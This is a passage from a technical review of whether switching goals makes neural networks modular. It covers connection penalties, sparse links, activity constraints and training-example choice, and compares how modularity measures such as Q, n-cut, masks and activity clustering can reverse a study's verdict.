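They did obtain modules from dropout, which silences randomly chosen neurons during training. If dropout silences a neuron with activity h with probability p, the average squared error in its output is ph². This error grows with the square of the activity, like the noise that produced modules in their main experiments. A replication that uses dropout by default would therefore add pressure towards modules, even under a fixed goal.

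### Penalties on distance

Liu, Khona and colleagues (2023), in *Growing Brains*, made long connections more expensive than short ones. They placed 400 recurrent neurons on a 20 × 20 grid and trained the network on Yang and colleagues' 20 tasks, with a cue. The loss was

L = L_tasks + λ ( Σ|w| + A · Σ d|w| )

where d is the distance that a recurrent connection spans. With A = 0, only the L1 penalty remains. The neurons could also swap places when that lowered the cost.

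Liu and colleagues grouped the neurons by the tasks they took part in, then checked whether members of a group were close together on the grid. One of their two measures was the share of neurons with no immediate neighbour from their own group. They compared each network with 10,000 copies in which they shuffled the positions of the important neurons. With the distance penalty, the groups were far more compact than in the shuffled copies. With the L1 penalty alone, or no penalty, they were no more compact than expected by chance.

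The L1 penalty was almost certain to fail because when A = 0, the loss doesn't depend on where the neurons are, so nothing draws members of a group together. The experiment shows that a distance penalty gathers the neurons of a functional group in one place, but not whether an L1 penalty makes the connections fall into groups. Testing that would require a measure that ignores position, such as Q.

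Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025), in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, varied the strength of a similar penalty while training agents by reinforcement learning in small grid worlds. In one task, the agent had to reach the correct one of two keys. In the other two, it had to reach a target while avoiding moving obstacles, on a flat grid in one task and a three-dimensional grid in the other. The network's input was the coordinates of the objects, and its output was the direction to move. It had two hidden layers of 32 neurons, and neurons could again swap places within a layer.

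As the penalty rose, the networks divided into one module for each axis of movement. Soligo and colleagues measured a module's isolation as

I = W_inside / ( W_inside + W_crossing )

where W_inside is the total size of the weights within the module and W_crossing is the total for weights that connect it to the rest of the network. Isolation, averaged over ten runs at each setting, increased with the penalty. The modules also had separate functions. In two example networks, disabling one module reduced movement along one axis by 83% and 95%. When the researchers trained an agent on the video game Pong, in which the paddle moves along only one axis, a single module formed. Here the number of modules followed the structure of the task, which is a useful check given that a connection cost can raise Q on tasks without parts.

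At the penalty where modules first appeared, the agents' success rate had fallen by 11.4% and 12.5% in the two obstacle tasks, but by only 0.8% in the key task. As the penalty rose further, the modules in the obstacle tasks became fully separate, but the networks also solved less of the task, relying more on the target's position and less on the obstacles. No matter how strong the penalty was, both modules in the key task kept using the input that identified the correct key, which works like a goal cue.

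Weighting the penalty by distance and letting neurons swap places both increased isolation, but the benefit shrank at high penalties. Soligo and colleagues suggest that strong sparsity isolates the paths by itself. *Space as Time Through Neuron Position Learning* (2025), however, reports that modularity kept rising with the strength of the penalty only in networks with a distance cost, while in the others it peaked at a weaker penalty. Testing a cost at only one penalty strength could therefore give misleading results.

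### How sparse the links have to be

An experimenter can also build modules into a network and test whether they specialise. Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, joined two recurrent networks of 25 neurons each and gave each one an image of a handwritten digit. The combined network had to name one of the two digits, and which one depended on whether the digits had the same parity (both even or both odd). Each part could therefore recognise its own digit and send the other only a single bit, indicating whether that digit was even.

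All connections within each part were present, and a fraction p of the 625 possible connections ran in each direction between the parts. With this layout,

Q = ½ · (1 − p) / (1 + p)

which gives the following values:

| Links in each direction | p | Q |
|---|---|---|
| 625 | 1 | 0 |
| 69 | 0.11 | 0.40 |
| 6 | 0.01 | 0.49 |
| 1 | 0.0016 | 0.498 |

Béna and Goodman measured specialisation in three ways. They trained a separate classifier to name each digit from the activity of each part, tested how much worse a classifier that used both parts performed when they silenced one, and compared a part's activity across trials in which one digit stayed the same and the other changed. On all three measures, specialisation was weak even when Q was above 0.4, and rose sharply only close to the maximum of 0.5.

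A penalty may give a retina network a fairly high Q and still leave its two halves able to share work. At a Q of 0.4, each half has 69 links to the other, enough to send much more than one bit. Cutting these 69 links to one removes nearly all the capacity for sharing work but raises Q by only about 0.1.

When both parts received both digits, specialisation was weaker and depended mainly on the size of the parts. They specialised when each was too small to recognise both digits. This setup is closer to a fully connected retina network, in which every neuron in the first hidden layer can read both halves of the image. A replication with large hidden layers would lack this pressure to specialise.

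The sparsely linked networks were also less accurate, so here too greater modularity came with worse performance. Béna and Goodman kept the goal fixed throughout, so they did not test whether switching goals would make the parts specialise at higher values of p. They suggest varying the environment as a next step.

### When non-negative activity separates subgoals

Limits on activity can separate neurons into modules without restricting connections. In *Range, Not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biological Inspired Representations*, Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024) derived an exact condition for this in a linear network that must encode and reproduce several variables. The network's hidden activity cannot be negative, and it minimises the sum of its average squared activity and a penalty on squared weights. ReLU neurons with activity and weight penalties create similar conditions in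 an ordinary network.

To see how the condition arises, suppose s₁ and s₂ are uncorrelated, have mean zero, and vary between −1 and 1. A mixed neuron outputs s₁ + s₂ + b, where b is the smallest offset that keeps the output from going negative. The network could instead split this neuron into two, one for each variable, each needing an offset of 1.

A neuron's average squared activity is its variance plus the square of its offset. The total variance is the same for both arrangements, so only the offsets matter. The offsets of the two separate neurons add 1² + 1² = 2. If s₁ and s₂ sometimes reach −1 together, the mixed neuron needs an offset of 2, which adds 4, so separate neurons have the lower total squared activity. But if the sum of s₁ and s₂ never falls below −1.2, the mixed neuron needs an offset of only 1.2, which adds 1.44, and mixing gives the lower total.

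For two variables with their means subtracted, the full condition is

( min(w₁s₁ + w₂s₂) )² + 2w₁w₂⟨s₁s₂⟩ > (w₁ min s₁)² + (w₂ min s₂)²

The angle brackets denote an average over the training examples. The sign of each variable is chosen so that its minimum is no further from the mean than its maximum. Dorrell and colleagues proved that the network with the lowest total penalty has separate neurons for each variable if and only if this inequality holds for every pair of non-zero weights w₁ and w₂. The inequality does not depend on the strength of the weight penalty. It always holds if the examples include every combination of the variables' extreme values, even when the variables are correlated.

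In one test, removing a single example turned the best linear network from modular to mixed. The same pattern appeared in non-linear networks, including one that had to report which region of an image contained a lit pixel and where in that region the pixel was. When all combinations were equally common, the hidden layer separated the two answers with ReLU neurons and the penalties, but not without these constraints. Removing combinations near the corners of the range caused much more mixing than either removing those along the diagonal or making the answers correlated while keeping every combination. Recurrent networks showed similar trends.

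Béna and Goodman found that the parts of their networks also stopped specialising when the two digits were usually equal. They attribute this to how much one digit then reveals about the other. The same correlation would also let a classifier name both digits from a part that processes only one. Dorrell and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring what a neuron's activity reveals about each variable once all the others are known.

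### Choosing the training examples

In the retina task, l and r can only be 0 or 1, so all four combinations are extremes. If each object is present in half of the images, the condition holds for any correlation between them except a perfect one. But it fails if the experimenter leaves out the images with no object and shows the other three kinds equally often. On those images, l + r − 1 is never negative, so a mixed neuron can compute it with little activity, outputting zero unless both objects are present.

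Under AND, three quarters of the answers are "no", so an experimenter might drop the empty images to make the classes more balanced, or withhold all images with both objects to test whether a network can generalise. Either choice would favour mixed neurons before the goal first switched. Weighting the examples differently would be safer than removing them, although a trained network may neglect examples that are too rare.

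When variables have more values, the condition can still hold despite small gaps in their combinations. In the digit-pair task, for example, excluding pairs of equal digits removes the extremes (0, 0) and (9, 9) but leaves (0, 1) and (8, 9). With equal weights, the left side of the inequality is still about 62, compared with 40.5 on the right. But always placing the smaller digit on the left removes every combination near (9, 0), so the condition fails.

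The fixed-goal and MVG networks also need to be trained on the same images. If the AND examples leave out empty images and the OR examples leave out images with both objects, an MVG network would be trained on all four combinations over time, while either fixed-goal network would be trained on only three. Any difference in modularity could then come from the images instead of the switching.

The theory assumes that the network has to reproduce both variables, but a retina network gives only one answer. Its last hidden layer could support both AND and OR with one neuron for "both objects" and another for "neither object". If all four combinations are equally common and activity is either 0 or 1, the average squared activities of these neurons sum to ¼ + ¼ = ½, compared with ½ + ½ = 1 for neurons that represent "left" and "right". A penalty on squared activity therefore favours mixing in that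 layer, and any left and right modules should appear earlier in the network. Adding the goal "left object but no right object" would force the last hidden layer to distinguish the two sides.

The way the input represents the variables also affects the outcome. *Convex Efficient Coding* (Dorrell, Latham and Whittington, 2026) extends the condition to inputs that are linear mixtures of the variables. When two variables overlap in the input, the weight penalty favours overlap in the hidden layer too. This can cause mixing where separate neurons would otherwise be optimal, and sometimes the reverse. The left and right objects occupy different pixels, but recognising them is a non-linear task, so the condition can suggest the outcome of a retina experiment but not guarantee it.

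### Testing switching and costs together

The 2005 experiments compared fixed and varying goals only in networks that were already under limits. To separate the two influences, an experiment needs four conditions: a fixed goal and varying goals, each with and without a cost. Existing studies fill them as follows, with Q where they report it:

| | No cost | With a cost or similar limit |
|---|---|---|
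| Fixed goal | Clune and colleagues (0.18); Chen and Murata (0.1865); Qian and colleagues; Béna and Goodman, dense links | Clune and colleagues (0.42); Chen and Murata (0.1995); Qian and colleagues; Béna and Goodman, sparse links; Dorrell and colleagues; Soligo and colleagues; Liu and colleagues, with a cue |
| Varying goals | Clune and colleagues (at best about as high as with a cost and a fixed goal); Sandbrink and colleagues, without gate penalties; the digit-pair run | Clune and colleagues (highest of the four); Chen and Murata (0.2041); Sandbrink and colleagues, with gate penalties |

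Only Clune and colleagues tested all four conditions, and they used evolution. Among the gradient-descent studies, Chen and Murata come closest. They scored three conditions on the same measure, omitting only switching without a cost.

Comparing the four scores gives the effect of switching with and without the penalty. If switching raises Q by 0.02 without the penalty and by 0.10 with it, the two reinforce each other, and a replication without the penalty would miss most of the effect. If switching raises Q by 0.10 without the penalty and not at all with it, the penalty may already have brought Q close to its maximum. The penalty should therefore be weak enough to leave room for Q to rise above its value under the fixed goal.

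The networks being compared also have to be equally accurate. Penalties and switching goals without a cue can both lower accuracy, and a network that performs only part of its task may look more modular for that reason alone. An experimenter could train each network at several penalty strengths and plot modularity against accuracy on the current goal, measured at the end of a switching interval, then compare the fixed-goal and MVG networks where their accuracies match. Soligo and colleagues used plots of this kind to compare penalties.

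All four conditions also need the same learning rate, because Chen and Murata's scores changed more with the learning rate than with switching. The penalty should be part of the loss, so that in plain gradient descent the learning rate scales the penalty and the task error equally. Chen and Murata's shrinkage was separate from the loss, so lowering the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.01 makes the shrinkage ten times as strong relative to each gradient step.

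Testing a cap on each neuron's inputs would need its own version of the experiment. Two randomly chosen pixels have a 43% chance of being on the same side of the retina, and three have a 14% chance. Evolution can replace an unhelpful connection, but gradient descent cannot move connections the experimenter has fixed. Each random wiring should therefore be trained once under a fixed goal and once under MVG, so that a lucky choice of pixels benefits both networks equally.

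## How the measure of modularity changes the verdict

The modularity scores in the earlier sections came from many procedures, which can give different results for the same network. To calculate a score, a researcher has to decide what counts as a node, how to measure the link between two nodes, how to search for modules and what to compare the result with. Each choice can create or hide a difference in score between networks trained with MVG and networks trained on a fixed goal.

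### Nodes and links

Most studies use neurons as the graph's nodes, or channels if the network is convolutional. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, object that a neuron can simply pass signals along. Two computations may use the same neurons but different weights, and a graph of neurons would then show them as overlapping. Leaving nodes out also affects the measured modularity, and Chen and Murata's graph omits the fully connected layers.

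Turning weights into links discards information. Researchers usually drop the signs and ignore the neurons' thresholds. If a ReLU neuron's threshold is so high that it never fires, it carries no signal, but its weights still count as connections. In a convolutional network, the nine weights of a filter have to become one number, and Chen and Murata used their variance. A filter with nine equal weights has zero variance, although it passes on a strong signal (the local average of the image). The Euclidean norm of the weights would count it as a strong connection.

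### One function, two scores

Suppose a linear network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and two outputs copies its input through two separate paths. It has four connections of strength 1, and each path has half of them, so Q is 2 × (½ − ¼) = 0.5.

Now rotate the hidden layer by 45 degrees and adjust the next layer to match:

h₁ = (x₁ + x₂)/√2  and  h₂ = (x₂ − x₁)/√2

y₁ = (h₁ − h₂)/√2 = x₁  and  y₂ = (h₁ + h₂)/√2 = x₂

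The network still copies its input exactly, but it now has eight connections, all of strength 0.71. No division into modules scores above zero, so Q is 0.

At a smaller angle θ, the connections along the two original paths have strength cos θ and those that cross between them have strength sin θ. Q then depends on how we convert weights into links:

| Rotation | Every non-zero weight counts as 1 | Absolute weights | Squared weights | Only the strongest half |
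|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10° | 0 | 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| 30° | 0 | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 45° | 0 | 0 | 0 | undefined (all equal) |

At 30 degrees, the same weights can give either the lowest or the highest score in the table, depending on how modularity is measured. Counting every non-zero weight would hide any effect of MVG in a network trained by backpropagation, because almost no weight is exactly zero. Discarding the weaker half of the weights can make a slight preference look like complete separation.

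### What the activation function allows

In a linear network, the rotation doesn't change the output because the second layer can undo it. A ReLU acts on each neuron separately, after the rotation and before the second layer reverses it. For the input (1, 0), the rotated hidden neurons receive 0.71 and −0.71. The ReLU sets the negative value to zero, and the output becomes (0.5, 0.5) instead of (1, 0).

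ReLU neurons can still be mixed. If the inputs lie between 0 and 1, adding 0.71 to the second hidden neuron keeps it from going negative, and the output layer can subtract this offset. The network then copies its input correctly with a Q of 0. But the offset raises the neuron's activity, so a penalty on activity can favour separate neurons, as in the theory of Dorrell and colleagues. Tanh is almost linear near zero (tanh 0.1 is 0.0997), so a tanh network with small activity can rotate its hidden layer with almost no effect on its output.

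ReLU does allow one other change that preserves the network's function. We can multiply a neuron's incoming weights and threshold by any positive number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number. This can change Q. In a network with four equally large layers, full connections between neighbouring layers and equal weights, putting the first two layers in one module and the last two in another gives a Q of 2/3 − 1/2 = 0.17. If we use this rescaling to double the first set of weights, divide the middle set by four and double the last, the same division scores 0.44.

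Switching goals could easily change how large the weights are in different layers, since the last layer has to change most at each switch. Q might then rise even if the network hasn't separated the subgoals. To prevent this, an experimenter can rescale the weights of each hidden ReLU neuron before calculating Q, so that its incoming and outgoing weights have the same sum of squares.

### Finding the modules and choosing a baseline

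The four-layer example also shows that the best-scoring modules may be unrelated to subgoals. The chance term in Q assumes that any two neurons can be connected, including two in the same layer. A feedforward network has no connections within a layer, so groups of adjacent layers can look like modules. In a fully connected retina network with equal weights, separating the first two layers from the last two gives a Q of about 0.05.

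In large networks, no known method is sure to find the best division into modules in a reasonable time. Divisions that group the neurons differently can also score almost equally well. A retina network avoids the first problem because its 15 neurons, including the inputs, can be divided into modules in only about 1.4 billion ways, and a computer can check them all. It would be even simpler to score the division expected from the subgoals, which puts the left half of the image and its detectors in one module and the right half and its detectors in another.

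The score then needs a null model, and different ones answer different questions:

| Comparison | What a higher score than this means |
|---|---|
| Untrained network | Training has changed the weights in a way that raises the score |
| Same weights, shuffled within each layer | The arrangement of the weights matters, not just their sizes |
| Network trained on a fixed goal | Switching goals, or something that changed along with it, raised the score |

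A test of MVG needs the last two together. Suppose an MVG network scores 0.30 and a fixed-goal network scores 0.25, but shuffling their weights lowers the scores to 0.26 and 0.20. The arrangement of the weights contributes only 0.04 in the MVG network, compared with 0.05 in the fixed-goal network, so the MVG network's higher score comes from the sizes of its weights. A few very large weights could have this effect, which is also a concern with Wu and Gu's results for small recurrent networks.

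### Are ordinary networks clusterable?

The most extensive work on null models for trained networks comes from Daniel Filan and colleagues at Berkeley. They used the normalised cut, or n-cut, instead of Q:

n-cut = Σₛ (total weight of connections leaving module s) / (sum of degrees in module s)

A lower n-cut means the network is more clusterable. In the rotation example, the n-cut rises from 0 for separate paths to 1 at 45 degrees, so it depends on the choice of axes, as Q does.

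Filan (2024), in *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks*, reports that trained networks are typically more clusterable than untrained ones, and often more clusterable than random networks with the same distribution of weights. For pruned networks, Filan shuffled the weights in two ways. The first shuffled all the entries of each weight matrix, including the zeros, which changed which neurons were connected. The second shuffled only the non-zero entries, which kept the wiring. A study that prunes its MVG networks should report both comparisons, because the first includes any structure that pruning created by deleting connections, while the second isolates how the remaining weights are arranged.

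In 2022, the AI Safety Camp group relayed a warning from Filan that when the Berkeley researchers repeated their experiments with a different measure, they found no more modularity than chance would produce. The group did not name the measure or give any figures, so we can't tell which experiments this affected. Filan's later thesis still reports clusterability, which suggests that the original result holds for the n-cut but may not hold for other measures.

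The AI Safety Camp group also reported very different answers from its two measures. One used the sizes of the weights and the other used derivatives, which show how much one neuron's activity changes when another's does. The group wrote that a network might show statistically significant modularity on one measure and none on the other, but it published no scores. Rescaling and inactive neurons could both cause such a disagreement, since they affect the two measures differently.

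The group also proposed measuring the information that neurons exchange. Two neurons that receive the same input will have related activity even if neither affects the other. To exclude the effect of shared input, an experimenter would set one neuron to values drawn from its usual range, regardless of the current input, and record how the other responds. As of 2022, the group had applied this only to a simple thought experiment and had not yet turned it into a full modularity score.

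On any measure, a network can be more clusterable than chance without having well-separated clusters. *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks* (Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) used a different measure and found that the clusters in trained networks were highly entangled. This is compatible with Filan's result, because a network can have slightly fewer connections between clusters than its shuffled copies and still have a great many.

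### Do the clusters do different work?

Filan also tested whether clusters matter to what a network does. One test silenced a cluster and measured the damage to performance. Another measured how consistently the neurons in a cluster responded to the same features of the input. Both tests compared each cluster with random groups of the same number of neurons from the same layer. Many clusters, but not all, stood out from the random groups. In one image classifier, the unusually consistent clusters came from grouping neurons by their activity, not by their weights. *Graphical Clusterability and Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (Casper, Hod and colleagues, 2022) likewise describes image classifiers as often highly clusterable, with clusters that specialise.

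These results show that structural clusters can also be functional, but raising a structural score does not necessarily increase specialisation. Golechha and colleagues added a term to the loss that rewarded separate clusters. The resulting networks had smaller circuits (the parts needed for a particular task), but their clusters were no more specialised by task. Béna and Goodman's results with sparsely linked networks also suggest that structural modularity does not guarantee specialisation. If switching goals raises Q, we still have to check whether the modules correspond to the subgoals.

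### Eight ways to group neurons

Activity offers an alternative to weights, but it brings its own choices. Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, compared four definitions of what makes two neurons similar:

- Their activities rise and fall together across images.
- They respond to the same changes in the input pixels.
- They affect the same outputs.
- The effect of one on the loss depends on the activity of the other.

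The first two measures are "upstream", based on what drives a neuron, and the last two are "downstream", based on what the neuron does to the output. Each had a raw version and one corrected for differences in scale, for a total of eight. For each version, Lange and colleagues built a graph of similarities and looked for the division with the highest Q. They trained more than 300 fully connected networks on handwritten digits. The basic design had two hidden layers of 64 neurons, and others were wider or deeper.

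The upstream measures mostly agreed with one another about which neurons belonged together, as did the downstream measures. But the two families agreed little with each other, even though every comparison used the same layer of the same network. Much of the agreement among downstream measures was present before training, whereas the agreement among upstream measures emerged during training. Training also slightly increased the agreement between the two families.

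The retina task can produce the largest possible disagreement. Suppose half of the neurons in the last hidden layer output l and the other half output r, all of them have equal weights to the single output, and the two objects appear independently. The first definition gives neurons on the same side a similarity of 1 and neurons on opposite sides a similarity of 0, so Q is 0.5. Either downstream definition makes all the neurons equally similar, because they all affect the same output in the same way, so Q is 0 even though the layer is perfectly modular. A researcher who used only a downstream measure would wrongly report that MVG had failed.

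Dropout can mislead in the opposite direction. Lange and colleagues expected it to lower Q by spreading functions over many neurons, but it raised Q, and its effect was the largest of the three methods they tested. The number of clusters hardly changed, but neurons within a cluster became near-copies of one another, perhaps so that the network could still work if one dropped out. The effect was much weaker in wider networks. Because this redundancy can raise Q without separating subgoals, MVG and fixed-goal networks should be trained with the same dropout rate, or none.

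Weight decay also raised Q. Lange and colleagues had not expected this, because rotation leaves the weight decay penalty unchanged. They also warn that the formula for chance in Q comes from the study of random graphs and may not describe the expected similarity between two neurons in a trained network.

### Searching for a subgoal with masks

Csordás and colleagues chose a function and looked for the weights the network needed to perform it, rather than using clustering. After training the network, they froze its weights and trained a mask that kept or deleted each one. The mask's loss combined the error on the chosen function with a penalty for keeping weights. The mask's values were probabilities while it was being trained, starting at 0.9, and became binary choices to keep or delete each weight at the end.

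In the first experiment, a network had to add or multiply two numbers modulo 100, depending on a cue. Csordás and colleagues trained one mask only on addition and another only on multiplication. The masks overlapped most in the first and last layers and less in between, so the network had partly separated the operations. Multiplication needed 3.8 times as many weights as addition.

The measure of overlap matters because multiplication used 3.8 times as many weights as addition. Even if multiplication used every weight that addition used, dividing the number of shared weights by the number that at least one function uses would give only 1/3.8, or 0.26. Dividing by the size of the smaller set would give 1. A left detector and a right detector may also differ in size, since the retina's two sets of patterns are slightly different, so a replication should report both figures.

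In the second experiment, the network had to compute a + b and c + d, with separate inputs and outputs for each sum. It could have used one adding circuit twice, but it mostly learned two. When Csordás and colleagues deleted the weights needed for the first sum from a feedforward network, accuracy on that sum fell from 100% to 20%, while accuracy on the other stayed at 94%. They conclude that whether two functions share weights depends more on where their inputs and outputs are located than on how similar the functions are. They suggest that ordinary networks can't easily route different signals into one shared component without also altering them.

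The retina's subgoals have separate inputs too. A fixed-goal network may therefore divide its weights somewhat between left and right without any switching, so only a greater division under MVG would count as an effect. Similarly, finding class-specific weights in one of Chen and Murata's image classifiers would not show that switching had produced them, because Csordás and colleagues found such weights in ordinary networks trained on all ten CIFAR-10 classes. Without its airplane-specific weights, a network tended to classify airplanes as birds or ships, which also often appear against blue backgrounds.

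A retina network never outputs l or r by itself, so an experimenter who wants to isolate l with a mask can use only images for which the correct answer is l. Under OR, these are the images without a right object, and the mask can delete the right detector. Under AND, they are the images with a right object, but the output neuron needs a signal from both sides to exceed its threshold, so the mask has to keep some of the right side's connections. The same network would therefore look less modular under AND than under OR. A fair comparison is between an MVG network at the end of an OR interval and a network trained only on OR.

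The masked network might also compute l in a way the full network doesn't, since deleting weights creates a new network. Applying the procedure to untrained networks would show how often this happens.

### Modules that single neurons do not show

The rotation example suggests looking for modules in combinations of neurons. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* looks for such modules in recurrent networks of 256 neurons trained with a cue on 11 of Yang and colleagues' tasks. Both the softplus and the tanh networks reached more than 95% accuracy on every task.

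The main comparison uses two tasks that share no computation: responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and choosing the stronger of two stimuli. In the softplus network, 74% of neurons varied mostly with one of these tasks, compared with 30% in the tanh network. By this measure, tanh produced a much less modular network.

The researchers then looked for two parts of the network's activity, one for each task, at three levels. At the strictest level, each part had to consist of whole neurons. At the next, the parts could be perpendicular directions in the space of activities, which amounts to rotating the hidden layer before dividing it. At the loosest level, the directions did not have to be perpendicular. The researchers trained each division so that either part contained enough information for its own task. Then they removed one part at every moment while the network ran, and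 measured how far accuracy fell on both tasks. The score is

DDI = (smaller drop on a part's own task) − (larger drop on the other task)

or zero if this is negative. DDI stands for double dissociation index. For example, if removing the two parts lowers accuracy on their own tasks by 60 and 50 percentage points, and on the other task by 10 and 5, the DDI is 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.40.

| How the parts may be formed | Softplus | Tanh |
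|---|---|---|
| Whole neurons, ranked by which task they vary with | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Whole neurons, grouped by training | 0.59 to 0.73 | 0.08 |
| Perpendicular directions | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Any independent directions | 0.70 | 0.47 |

The tanh network thus had separable parts, but hardly any of the separation lined up with individual neurons. It was still less separable than the softplus network at every level, so the activation function affected how separable the network was as well as how closely the separation aligned with neurons.

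A second set of ten tanh networks received noisy evidence about motion and colour, and a cue for which one to report. In these networks, whole neurons and perpendicular directions gave scores not much above zero, while the loosest level gave about 0.26. A search through so many possible directions might find a division in any network, so the researchers ran two controls on these networks. Random divisions with the same amount of stretching scored 0.0009, and divisions trained on shuffled answers scored 0.010.

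The search also failed, as it should, on two pairs of tasks that shared their main computation, where the best score was about 0.05 with softplus and almost zero with tanh. The goals in MVG share subgoals by design. L AND R and L OR R differ only in the final step, so an attempt to separate the two goals should fail even in a perfectly modular retina network. The test has to separate the left subgoal from the right one instead.

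### What a null result on neurons or weights means

If an MVG network is no more modular than a fixed-goal network by Q, n-cut or single-neuron activity, we can conclude that switching did not align subgoals with neurons. The subgoals may still occupy separate directions. The same is true of other null results, such as those for Yang and colleagues' tanh networks and Qian and colleagues' noise-free networks. Qian and colleagues' explanation is that most solutions mix the inputs early and unmix them later, which we would expect if the information stayed separable.

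Finding such directions could support the idea behind the 2005 result, that switching goals leads a network to keep the parts of its task ready to recombine. The digit-pair example showed that gradient descent can relearn the output weights equally fast after a rotation, so a network may not need aligned neurons to benefit from this. Finding the directions would not reproduce the 2005 result itself, which concerned wiring.

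However, a subspace test can be too easy to pass. It detects two separate parts in the linear copying network at every angle, because the hidden layer has to preserve both inputs. Any network that preserves l and r as independent directions might also pass, whether or not its goal ever switched. A retina network needs only l + r in its last hidden layer, so it could fail the test there with or without switching goals, and testing the earlier layers would be more informative.

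The activation-change score from the digit-pair run doesn't solve this problem, because it can't show whether the responses to the two digits are separable.

### A minimal set of measurements

No single score covers wiring, function and separation by direction. A test of MVG in a small network could measure all three with little extra work, provided it also records accuracy and uses several random starts. The table compares this list with the three gradient-descent experiments that switched between conflicting goals without a cue and looked for modules:

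| Measurement | Digit-pair run | Chen and Murata | Sandbrink and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same network trained on a fixed goal | Yes | Yes, but at a lower learning rate | No |
| Several random starts per condition | About four | No, in the main comparison | Ten |
| Weight-based score, compared with shuffled weights | No | Q, compared with untrained networks | No |
| Test of which parts serve which subgoal | No | No | Yes, by comparing paths with teachers |
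| Same test for combinations of neurons | No | No | No |
| Accuracy on the current goal and speed of recovery after a switch | Not reported | Yes | Yes |

The linear model of Kashtan and colleagues includes a fixed-goal comparison and a structural score. Its weights define the function directly, and it has no hidden neurons whose rotation could hide modular structure. In a network with hidden neurons, experimenters should test for subgoals before searching for clusters. On the retina task, they can silence each hidden neuron in turn and record the errors separately for images that differ only on the left and images that differ only on the right. They can then repeat the test on rotated combinations of neurons, choosing the rotation on one set of images and measuring the damage on another.
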